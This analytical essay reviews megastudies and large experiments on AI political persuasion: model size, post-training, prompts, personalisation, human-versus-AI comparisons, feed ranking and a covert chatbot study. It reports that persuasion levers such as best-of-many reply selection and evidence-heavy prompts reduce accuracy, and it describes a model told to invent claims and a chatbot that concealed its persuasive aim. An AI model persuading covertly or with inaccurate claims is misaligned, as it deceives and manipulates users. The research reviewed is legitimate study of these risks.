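One of the 25 treatments was a chatbot that asked people to guess where each party's supporters stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the two sides really were. It reduced hostility by 3.3 points, a highly significant result that researchers testing the chatbot alone could have presented as a success. But the average reduction across all 25 treatments was 5.0 points, and the chatbot did significantly better than only three of the others.

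### Climate beliefs in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) combined a megastudy with a many-lab study. Their open call produced 36 proposals, which they reduced to 11 treatments. Each had to take five minutes or less on average. Teams around the world translated the materials, recruited participants locally and randomly assigned them to one of the treatments or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The analysis included 59,440 people in 63 countries.

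The results differed across the four outcomes. Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3 points out of 100, when people read about recent disasters in their region and then wrote about how climate change would affect their community. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter for a child to read as an adult in 2055. Gloomy messages raised willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%. For the last outcome, participants could do a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. No treatment increased the number of trees, and several reduced it.

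The treatments that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for treatment length in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and five of the shorter treatments seemed to increase planting. A common outcome allows a fair comparison only if the treatments leave people equally able to do the task.

Using many labs also lets researchers compare populations. The best treatments had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the whole sample. Results for single countries are far less certain. The researchers offer an online tool for looking up these results, and mention that a message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania but lowered it by 5% in Canada. Romania had 411 participants, or about 34 for each of the 12 conditions.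 If policy support there has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a treatment effect is nearly 5 points, so chance could easily produce a result like this. With 63 countries, 11 treatments and four outcomes, there are 2,772 such effects, and some will be striking even if the countries don't differ.

### How well experts forecast the results

Megastudies would be a waste of money if experts could predict which treatments work. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared experts' forecasts with the results of several large projects. For the gym study, 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. Their forecasts had an average squared error of 6.02, compared with 0.03 for predicting that no programme would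 have an effect.

The gym forecasts also failed to predict which programmes would do better, but this was a weak test. Collins notes that each forecaster judged only three programmes, so each programme received about five forecasts from practitioners, and that the measured effects were imprecise. In the Walmart study, forecasters judged all 22 treatments. Laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, while forecasts by the scientists who had contributed treatments were uncorrelated with them.

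It is less clear whether the scientists overestimated the effect of the Walmart messages. The average message raised vaccination by 2.1 percentage points. Bowen calculates that the scientists expected 4.5 points, but Collins reports that they underestimated the effect by about a quarter. Bowen's figure comes from only 24 forecasters, so a few extreme guesses could have shifted the average a lot.

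In the democracy study, 98 academics and 51 practitioners expected the treatments that reduced hostility most to also reduce support for violence most. They predicted a correlation of about 0.5 across treatments, but the actual correlation was −0.02. The climate researchers also ran a forecasting experiment on their American results. Academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

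Predicting no effect for every treatment is a useful check on optimism, but it cannot help anyone choose between treatments because it ranks them all equally. Experts forecast so poorly that there is good reason to test many treatments. Their poor forecasts are also a problem for megastudies, because organisers rely on expert judgement to decide what to test. Some of the best ideas for the democracy study may have been among the 227 that were left out of the experiment. Researchers now also ask language models to forecast treatment effects.

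### Multiple comparisons

Testing many treatments creates many chances for a false positive. If all 53 gym programmes had been useless, testing each one at the 5% significance level would still have produced two or three false positives on average.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each gym programme would then need a p-value below 0.05/53, or about 0.0009. Collins estimates by eye that about half a dozen would pass. This correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects.

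A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For the Walmart study, Milkman and her co-authors used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the 22 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/22, the next with 0.05 × 2/22, and so on up to 0.05. Researchers find the largest p-value below its own threshold, then count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The gym researchers used a related method and estimated a false discovery rate of about 5%, so roughly one of their 24 successes was probably a false positive.

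A megastudy still has this problem, but it makes the number of tests public. If 53 teams had run separate experiments and published only the successes, readers could not have made any of these corrections.

### The winner's curse and the uncertain top rank

Corrections for multiple testing help determine whether treatments beat the control group, but they don't correct for the winner's curse, so the best treatment's measured effect is still likely to be too high.

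Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average of all the treatments. Suppose the treatments in a megastudy raise support for a policy by 2 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences is

1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 1 / 3.25 = 0.31

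A treatment with a measured effect of 5 points is 3 points above the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the best guess is that only 31% of this lead is real:

2 + 0.31 × (5 − 2) ≈ 2.9

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the true effect probably lies between 1.3 and 4.6. Researchers don't know the spread of the true effects in advance, but they can estimate it from the results. Here the estimates would have a variance of about 3.25, of which sampling error explains 2.25, leaving 1 for the true effects. The James–Stein procedure, which Duckworth and Milkman recommend for the winning treatment, uses this idea. It can underestimate the effect of a truly exceptional treatment, because it pulls that estimate towards the average too.

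The same example shows why the ranking of the top treatments is so uncertain. Suppose the runner-up has a measured effect of 4 points, which shrinks to 2.6. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the winner has only about a 60% chance of really being the better of the two. But if the control group is large, the average effect of 20 such treatments would have a standard error of only about 0.3 points. The researchers could be sure that the treatments work on average and still have little idea which is best.

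Real megastudies show this pattern. In an earlier vaccination study with 19 messages, the average effect was clear, but the researchers could not rule out that all 19 were equally effective. In the democracy study, a video of people with opposing politics getting along reduced hostility the most. It was significantly better than 21 of the other 24 treatments, but the top four all reduced hostility by 9.0 to 10.5 points. An organisation choosing among these four could reasonably pick the cheapest.

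Testing the leading treatments again on new participants is a better check than any formula. Collins suggests that the gym researchers could have done this for another four weeks. For the Walmart result, Duckworth and Milkman point to two other studies in which similar text messages increased vaccination against flu and COVID-19.

### Finding what works without knowing why

Collins also objects that the gym study tested dozens of separate ideas without a theory of human decisions. The programmes differed in many ways at once, so even if one had clearly done best, the study would not have shown which of its features mattered. Four programmes, for example, told members how common exercise is. Saying that exercise was common and becoming more so added 0.35 visits a week, while saying only that it was common had an effect of −0.03. When the messages described exercise as uncommon, adding that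 it was becoming more common went with a smaller effect, 0.05 visits instead of 0.19. Only the difference between the first two messages was statistically significant. The messages also took the form of a quiz, which may itself have had an effect.

Duckworth and Milkman accept part of this criticism. They write that organisers have so far collected ideas from researchers without systematically exploring the range of possible treatments. Their partial remedy is to compare the features of successful and unsuccessful treatments. In the Walmart study, repeated messages did better than single ones, and wording that implied the vaccine already belonged to the patient did better than other wording. The researchers had not randomised these features independently of the messages' other content, so the comparison could only suggest an explanation. Follow-up experiments found that part of the benefit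 came from a sense of exclusivity.

Megastudies can also test theories. Many political scientists believed that hostility between parties increases support for undemocratic behaviour. If so, treatments that reduce hostility should also reduce that support. Voelkel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between treatments' effects on hostility and their effects on undemocratic practices, and almost no correlation between effects on hostility and effects on violence. With 25 treatments, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.59, so it doesn't exclude the expected link. The result for violence is harder to reconcile with the theory. An experiment with a single treatment could not have produced that result, because the correlation is measured across treatments.

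Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues have proposed a more radical alternative called integrative experiment design. Researchers would first list the dimensions along which experiments on a question can differ, so that every possible experiment is a point in one space. For persuasive chatbots, the dimensions might include the length of the conversation, the topic, the model and whether the chatbot uses evidence. Four lengths, ten topics and five models, each with or without evidence, make 400 possible experiments. Researchers would run a sample of these, perhaps choosing each new batch where their predictions are least certain, and judge theories by how well they predict the results of experiments not yet run. An ordinary megastudy falls short of this because its treatments don't have known positions in a common space.

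Critics doubt that anyone can draw up such a space. Just 20 features, each present or absent, produce more than a million possible experiments, and researchers need a theory to decide which 20 to include. The psychologists Mario Gollwitzer and Johannes Prager argued in a published commentary that setting up the space could be uninformative, inefficient or even impossible. They would rather design experiments for which competing theories predict different results.

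Duckworth and Milkman defend megastudies on more practical grounds. They recommend ordinary experiments for testing a single hypothesis, and megastudies for officials who must choose one or two solutions to an urgent problem. These officials can use a good message before anyone understands why it works. This defence is weaker when the treatment soon goes out of date. A ranking of chatbots loses much of its value when developers replace the models, but knowing that evidence makes a chatbot more persuasive may still be useful for the next model. Chatbots also suit the mapping approach unusually well, because a researcher can change one feature, such as the use of evidence, by editing a line of the prompt.

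## Large experiments on what makes AI persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion take advantage of how easily researchers can change a chatbot. They vary the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it has about the user, and measure how much each affects people's opinions.

### The standard experiment

Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with an AI that argues for one side or to a control group, whose members either chat with an AI about something neutral or have no conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

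The change in views among people who talked with the AI would be a poor measure of persuasion on its own. People who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, because chance contributed to the first answer. If the AI always argues against a person's starting view, this drift looks like persuasion. The control group drifts too, so subtracting its change removes the drift.

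The first rating also makes the comparison more precise. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the first explains 64% of the variance in the second (0.8²), so the experiment needs only about a third as many people. A standard deviation of 25 points would in effect shrink to 15 (25 × √0.36).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, and the experiments covered 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Conversations persuaded people more than 200-word messages did. Reading a message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A month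 later, about 40% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers used a factorial design, randomising each feature of the chatbot separately. One person who talked with GPT-4.5 under a storytelling prompt and without personalisation provides evidence on the model, the prompt and personalisation. The design can therefore test many features with far fewer people than a megastudy that needs a full-sized group for every combination.

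### Model size, training and prompts

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. Hackenburg and his co-authors measured a model's size by the computation used in the first stage. This varied more than ten-thousandfold across the models, and each tenfold increase added 1.6 points of persuasion (confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1).

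Commercial models differ in post-training as well as size, so the researchers gave a set of open models identical conversational training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation under the overall trend. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so the comparison cannot show which kind of post-training made the difference.

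Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried two methods of their own. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect. The other method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open models, but only 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial ones. The method made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need the largest models to persuade people.

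The researchers also wrote eight prompts. One told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy from research on political persuasion. The most persuasive prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two well-known strategies did worse than the plain prompt: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins with long, sympathetic listening. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per claim. The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, so something else about those prompts could explain part of the difference.

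Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) have since reused the information prompt, with a different result, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested newer models on 19,145 people and two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage. In their first experiment, the information prompt was no more persuasive overall than a plain one. With GPT-4.1, it raised the share of people who agreed with the AI by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for the plain prompt. With the other three models, the information prompt did better by 0.7 to 1.8 points, differences that could be due to chance.

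Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of the prompt depends on the model. The 2025 experiments provided earlier evidence for this, since the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o. But the two projects also differed in country, issues and outcome measure, so their results could differ for several reasons.

### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI that persuades with facts is less worrying if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it judged 81% of them accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the AI's. All those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so this check is weaker evidence that the AI's ratings allow fair comparisons between models.

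Most changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Choosing the most promising of several replies reduced accuracy by 2.2 points in the open models.

False claims don't seem to make AI more persuasive. In one treatment arm, the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, and this did not increase its effect on people. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A simpler explanation is that models make more mistakes when they have to produce more claims.

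Hackenburg and his co-authors also estimated the effect of combining the best model, training and prompt. They repeatedly used one part of the data to predict which conversations in another part would be most persuasive, because picking the combination with the highest measured effect would have risked overestimating that effect (the winner's curse). The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, roughly twice the usual share.

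### AI against expert persuaders

These effects are hard to judge without comparing AI with human persuaders. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots changed more minds about immigration than a short campaign video, but a video cannot answer questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by having both AI and human persuaders use text chat. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The AI used the information prompt in the three experiments on political opinions.

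The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a four-round contest. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. In every group except the ordinary workers, the best persuader won £1,000.

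| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

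Limiting the AI's message length and speed made a larger difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters (difference 0.0, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the volume of information. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across human and AI conditions. But the limits changed length and delay together, and participants enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. An experiment that varied length, delay and number of claims separately could isolate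 it. The chat window may also have given the AI an advantage, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Petitions and donations

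Campaigns usually want people to act as well as agree. In the fourth expert experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI group nor the canvasser group gave detectably more than the control group.

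*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on real petitions with 14,779 adults in the UK. After talking with an AI, participants could sign a petition by entering their name and email address, which the researchers passed on to the campaign. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

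The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people. The strategies included arousing emotion, making a concrete plan to act, asking for gradually larger commitments, and giving facts about the issue. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Giving facts raised it least, by 16.2 points, although that strategy was among the best at changing opinions.

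Treatments that changed opinions more did not generally produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both figures are very uncertain. With only eight strategies, the confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible.

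The randomised comparison of prompts is better evidence. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, but it did not increase signing more than the other prompts did. Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that changing minds and mobilising supporters are separate processes. If they are right, ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions is a poor way to predict which would bring a campaign the most signatures.

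### Why studies disagree about personalisation

Many people worry that AI will use personal information to tailor persuasive arguments to each person. The results of three prominent studies seem to conflict on how well this works.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, with a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. In the best-known result, GPT-4 with this personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had none. That comparison changes both the type of opponent and the use of personal data.

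The other published results separate the effect of debating an AI from the effect of giving it personal data. GPT-4 without personal data had 21.9% higher odds than human opponents, and adding the data raised its odds by another 48.7%. Multiplying the two gives the headline figure (1.219 × 1.487 = 1.81). Only the 48.7% concerns personalisation of the AI, and the original article called that difference significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* reporting a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

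*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the headline figure of 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. On that basis, the study personalises the messages of every model it compares, so it cannot test whether personalisation helps.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared tailored and generic messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two American experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 people, GPT-4 wrote a single message about immigration or school teaching. Both kinds of message persuaded people, and tailoring made no clear difference. Hackenburg and colleagues used a far larger sample and found that personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

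| | Salvi and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten-minute structured debate | One written message | Free conversation |
| Comparison for the best-known result | Human without personal data | Generic AI message | AI without personal data |
| Participants | 900 | 3,681 in two experiments | 76,977 in three experiments |
| Result for personalised against generic AI | 48.7% higher odds, not significant | No clear difference | 0.43 points higher |

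Statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, explains much of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have missed an effect of 0.43 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that effect is about 0.02 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an experiment would need about 53,000 people per group, or 19,000 if it also used a first rating as informative as the one in the earlier example. After a standard conversion, the corrected debate result has an interval from about −0.02 to 0.45 SD, which includes Hackenburg's estimate. The three studies are therefore compatible with a small benefit from personalisation.

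Personalisation may still matter more in some settings. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument could be more valuable there than in a long conversation, where the AI can try a dozen. A chatbot without personal data also learns about its partner during a conversation, which may shrink the gap between the personalised and generic versions. Nobody has tested either explanation in an experiment that varies both the length of the exchange and the use of personal data.

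The choice of comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. In two studies of charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared personalised messages with generic ones and with messages tailored to the wrong kind of person. The mismatched messages did worst in both studies, but personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one. A researcher who compared personalised messages only with mismatched ones would have found a benefit both times. Evidence on personalisation was scarce until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

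### How close these experiments come to megastudies

The experiments by Hackenburg and his co-authors fit the broad definition of a megastudy because they have many treatments, common outcomes and large samples. They go further than most megastudies in the range of issues they cover. Nearly 700 of the issues came from polling topics and a systematic list that GPT-4o helped to write, so the main results don't depend on a few topics that happened to suit the AI.

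The three projects were not independent of one another. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Christopher Summerfield took part in all of them, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was involved in each. The same small group chose the strategies, wrote most of the prompts, picked the outcomes and analysed the data. Preregistration limits their freedom to choose results afterwards, but it doesn't broaden the range of ideas. The registered plan also didn't include the separate analysis of commercial models, which found no reliable benefit from size.

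The small number of prompts matters most when a strategy fails, because with one prompt per strategy, nobody can tell whether the strategy or the prompt was weak. Storytelling did badly, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested it with a prompt about sharing personal experiences, which an AI doesn't have. Deep canvassing also did badly, but experienced canvassers might have written better instructions for it. In the first petition experiment, the researchers partly addressed this problem by drawing prompts from a set of 200, but they combined the results into one condition for their main comparisons.

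The data and code for the expert experiments are public, so other teams can repeat the statistical analysis. But the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Other teams therefore can't count the claims with their own method, and the explanation for the AI's advantage depends on that count.

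### What an open call would add

An open call for persuasion strategies would bring in ideas from campaigners, salespeople and researchers who doubt that information matters most in persuasion. Several teams could write prompts for the same strategy, and the spread of their results would measure how much the wording matters. But publishing the best entries would help people who want to manipulate others.

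An open call for protective measures would carry less of this risk, and one promising measure already exists. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning, shown to some participants before they talked with a persuasive AI. It explained that developers and others can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable extra benefit.

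That percentage depends on the analysis. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each issue or style of argument and then averaged them. They also report an average reduction of 2.1 points, which is about a quarter of the 8.4 points that opinions moved on average in the group without a warning. The two averages weight the issues differently, so neither ratio is definitive, but "about half" is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The experiments also had no group that talked with a neutral AI, so some of the 8.4 points may be drift.

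Another possible protection is limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed. In the expert experiments, this removed about 30% of the AI's effect (4.2 of 13.8 points). These results don't show that the warning works better, because the two protections were tested in different countries, on different issues and with different models. A megastudy could test both on the same people, along with other protections, such as showing users the AI's instructions, checking its claims on screen or having a second AI argue the other side.

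Such a study would be feasible by this field's standards. With an effective standard deviation of 15 points, it would need about 900 people per measure for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Twenty measures and a control group of 4,000 would require about 22,000 people, less than a third as many as in the 2025 experiments. The best few measures would then need a second test on new participants.

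The organisers would have to choose outcomes carefully. A warning that makes people ignore every AI would look successful in an experiment where the AI only argues for one side of a political dispute, but it could also stop people from accepting accurate corrections, such as those in the conspiracy dialogues. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test the warning on an AI that gave accurate and useful information. A megastudy could randomly assign each participant to a misleading or an accurate AI, and reward interventions that reduce the influence of the misleading AI while preserving the influence of the accurate one.

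## Field experiments on AI-ranked feeds and covert chatbot persuasion

In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group talks with the chatbot because the researchers pay them to. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and note that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. Outside a study, people can ignore a persuasive chatbot or never come across one. Two field experiments have measured AI's influence during ordinary computer use. One changed the social media posts people saw, and the other gave people a chatbot to use for eight weeks.

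### A competition for better feeds

Social media platforms use AI to choose which posts each user sees, mainly by predicting what will attract clicks, comments and viewing time. Critics worry that this favours posts that deepen hostility between supporters of rival parties. Researchers working with Meta tested only a few simple changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds, such as showing posts in chronological order, and detected no effect on polarisation.

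The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used an open competition, inspired by the democracy megastudy, to find other algorithms worth testing. Expert judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries. The finalists had about a month to turn their ideas into working software, and those who met the deadline shared $50,000. The organisers could afford to test at most five algorithms, so they held a second round of judging.

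*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment. Three of its five algorithms came from the competition. The organisers chose the other two, which both used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund those arms. One of the 15 judges was a member of a winning team, which is a potential conflict of interest.

| Algorithm | Chosen by | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
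|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Organisers | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Organisers | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD (significant) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Competition | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 SD |
| Diverse Approval | Competition | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 SD |
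| Add News | Competition | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD (significant) |

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the text of the next few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged after the same half-second delay. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election and included 9,386 people, about two-sevenths of them in the control group.

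This was a megastudy in the broad sense because the treatments shared a population, control group and set of outcomes. The organisers' two algorithms began in early September, but software problems delayed the other three until October. The last survey took place in January, so it measured attitudes after three or four months of treatment.

### Small effects and informative nulls

The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, or how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. Across all five algorithms, the index fell by an average of 0.027 SD (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.051). The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties averaged about 40 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. But the 1.5-point change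 is not significant at the 5% level on its own, since its confidence interval runs from just below zero to 3.0.

The result for the whole index is also fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, but the researchers registered ten primary outcomes, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The preregistration did not specify exactly how to combine the survey questions into the index.

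There was no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. The interval for support for violence rules out a reduction of more than about 0.015 SD, which fits the democracy megastudy, where there was no clear link between hostility and violence. Add News, which was designed to increase knowledge of current events, had no detectable effect on it but had the largest estimated effect on polarisation.

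Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. This result would survive the Bonferroni correction.

The organisers emphasise that less polarisation need not mean less use, because treated participants spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, though less time on Facebook and Reddit. That figure is supposed to cover all five algorithms, but it is identical to the figure for the organisers' two algorithms. The simple average of the five estimates is only 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment, so the three algorithms that started late probably had almost no matching control participants and contributed almost nothing to the pooled figure. The polarisation result comes from a different model without this problem.

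### What pooling gained and what it lost

Stray and colleagues registered the pooled comparison as their main analysis before the treatments began. If all five algorithms have a true effect of 0.027 SD, each one alone had about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result, because the standard error of each estimate was about 0.018. Pooling cut the standard error to 0.012 and raised the chance to about 60%. It could not raise the chance much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the control group, which pooling does not enlarge.

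Registering this choice in advance also kept the researchers from building the paper around whichever algorithm happened to do best. However, the average of the five algorithms gives a less specific answer. It shows only that changes of this general kind can reduce polarisation, while a platform would have to adopt a particular algorithm.

The results for single algorithms are too uncertain to show which worked best. In the blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers acknowledge that they lacked the statistical power to tell the algorithms apart. The best and worst estimates differ by 0.033 SD, with a standard error of roughly 0.02. The five estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the algorithms worked equally well. The winner's curse also applies, because an estimate had to be at least about 0.035 SD to reach significance.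 If the true effects are all close to 0.027 SD, the two significant results must be overestimates.

Stray and colleagues suggest that moving toxic posts down may be important, because the algorithm that did so had a significant effect and the one that only moved good posts up did not. They note that the two algorithms did not differ significantly from each other, so this is a hypothesis for another experiment to test. That experiment would need about eight times as many people per algorithm to reliably detect a difference of 0.02 SD between the two.

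### Who stayed in the experiment

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Among participants, 5,700 answered the survey just before the election and 3,739 the last one. The organisers had hoped for up to 12,000.

The early losses could not have biased the comparison between algorithms, because nobody's feed changed for at least two weeks after sign-up. Later losses could have, for instance if the people most annoyed by a new feed left. Treated and control participants completed the later surveys at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people left each group. The losses also reduced precision and make the results harder to generalise, because those who remained were willing to let researchers monitor their browsing, and 62% of them supported or leaned towards the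 Democrats.

The organisers expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such an algorithm. The extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, and participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the monitored browser. A platform-wide change might also lead less polarised users to share less polarising posts, and give journalists and politicians a reason to write differently. The argument about phones is plausible, since people would spend more time on the re-ranked feeds. The other two are guesses about how people would respond, which an experiment that changes feeds one user at a time cannot test. Some writers might instead learn to make divisive posts that the classifiers score as constructive.

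### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that, unlike an algorithm that ranks posts, argued with people, but concealed its purpose. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

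Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a binary question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of each effect was at most about 0.04 SD. The covert effect is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but very unlikely to be half as large as the open conversation's.

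This was a three-arm experiment, not a megastudy. It tested one covert chatbot on one policy, so it provides no estimate of how much the effect would vary across topics or ways of hiding the chatbot's aim.

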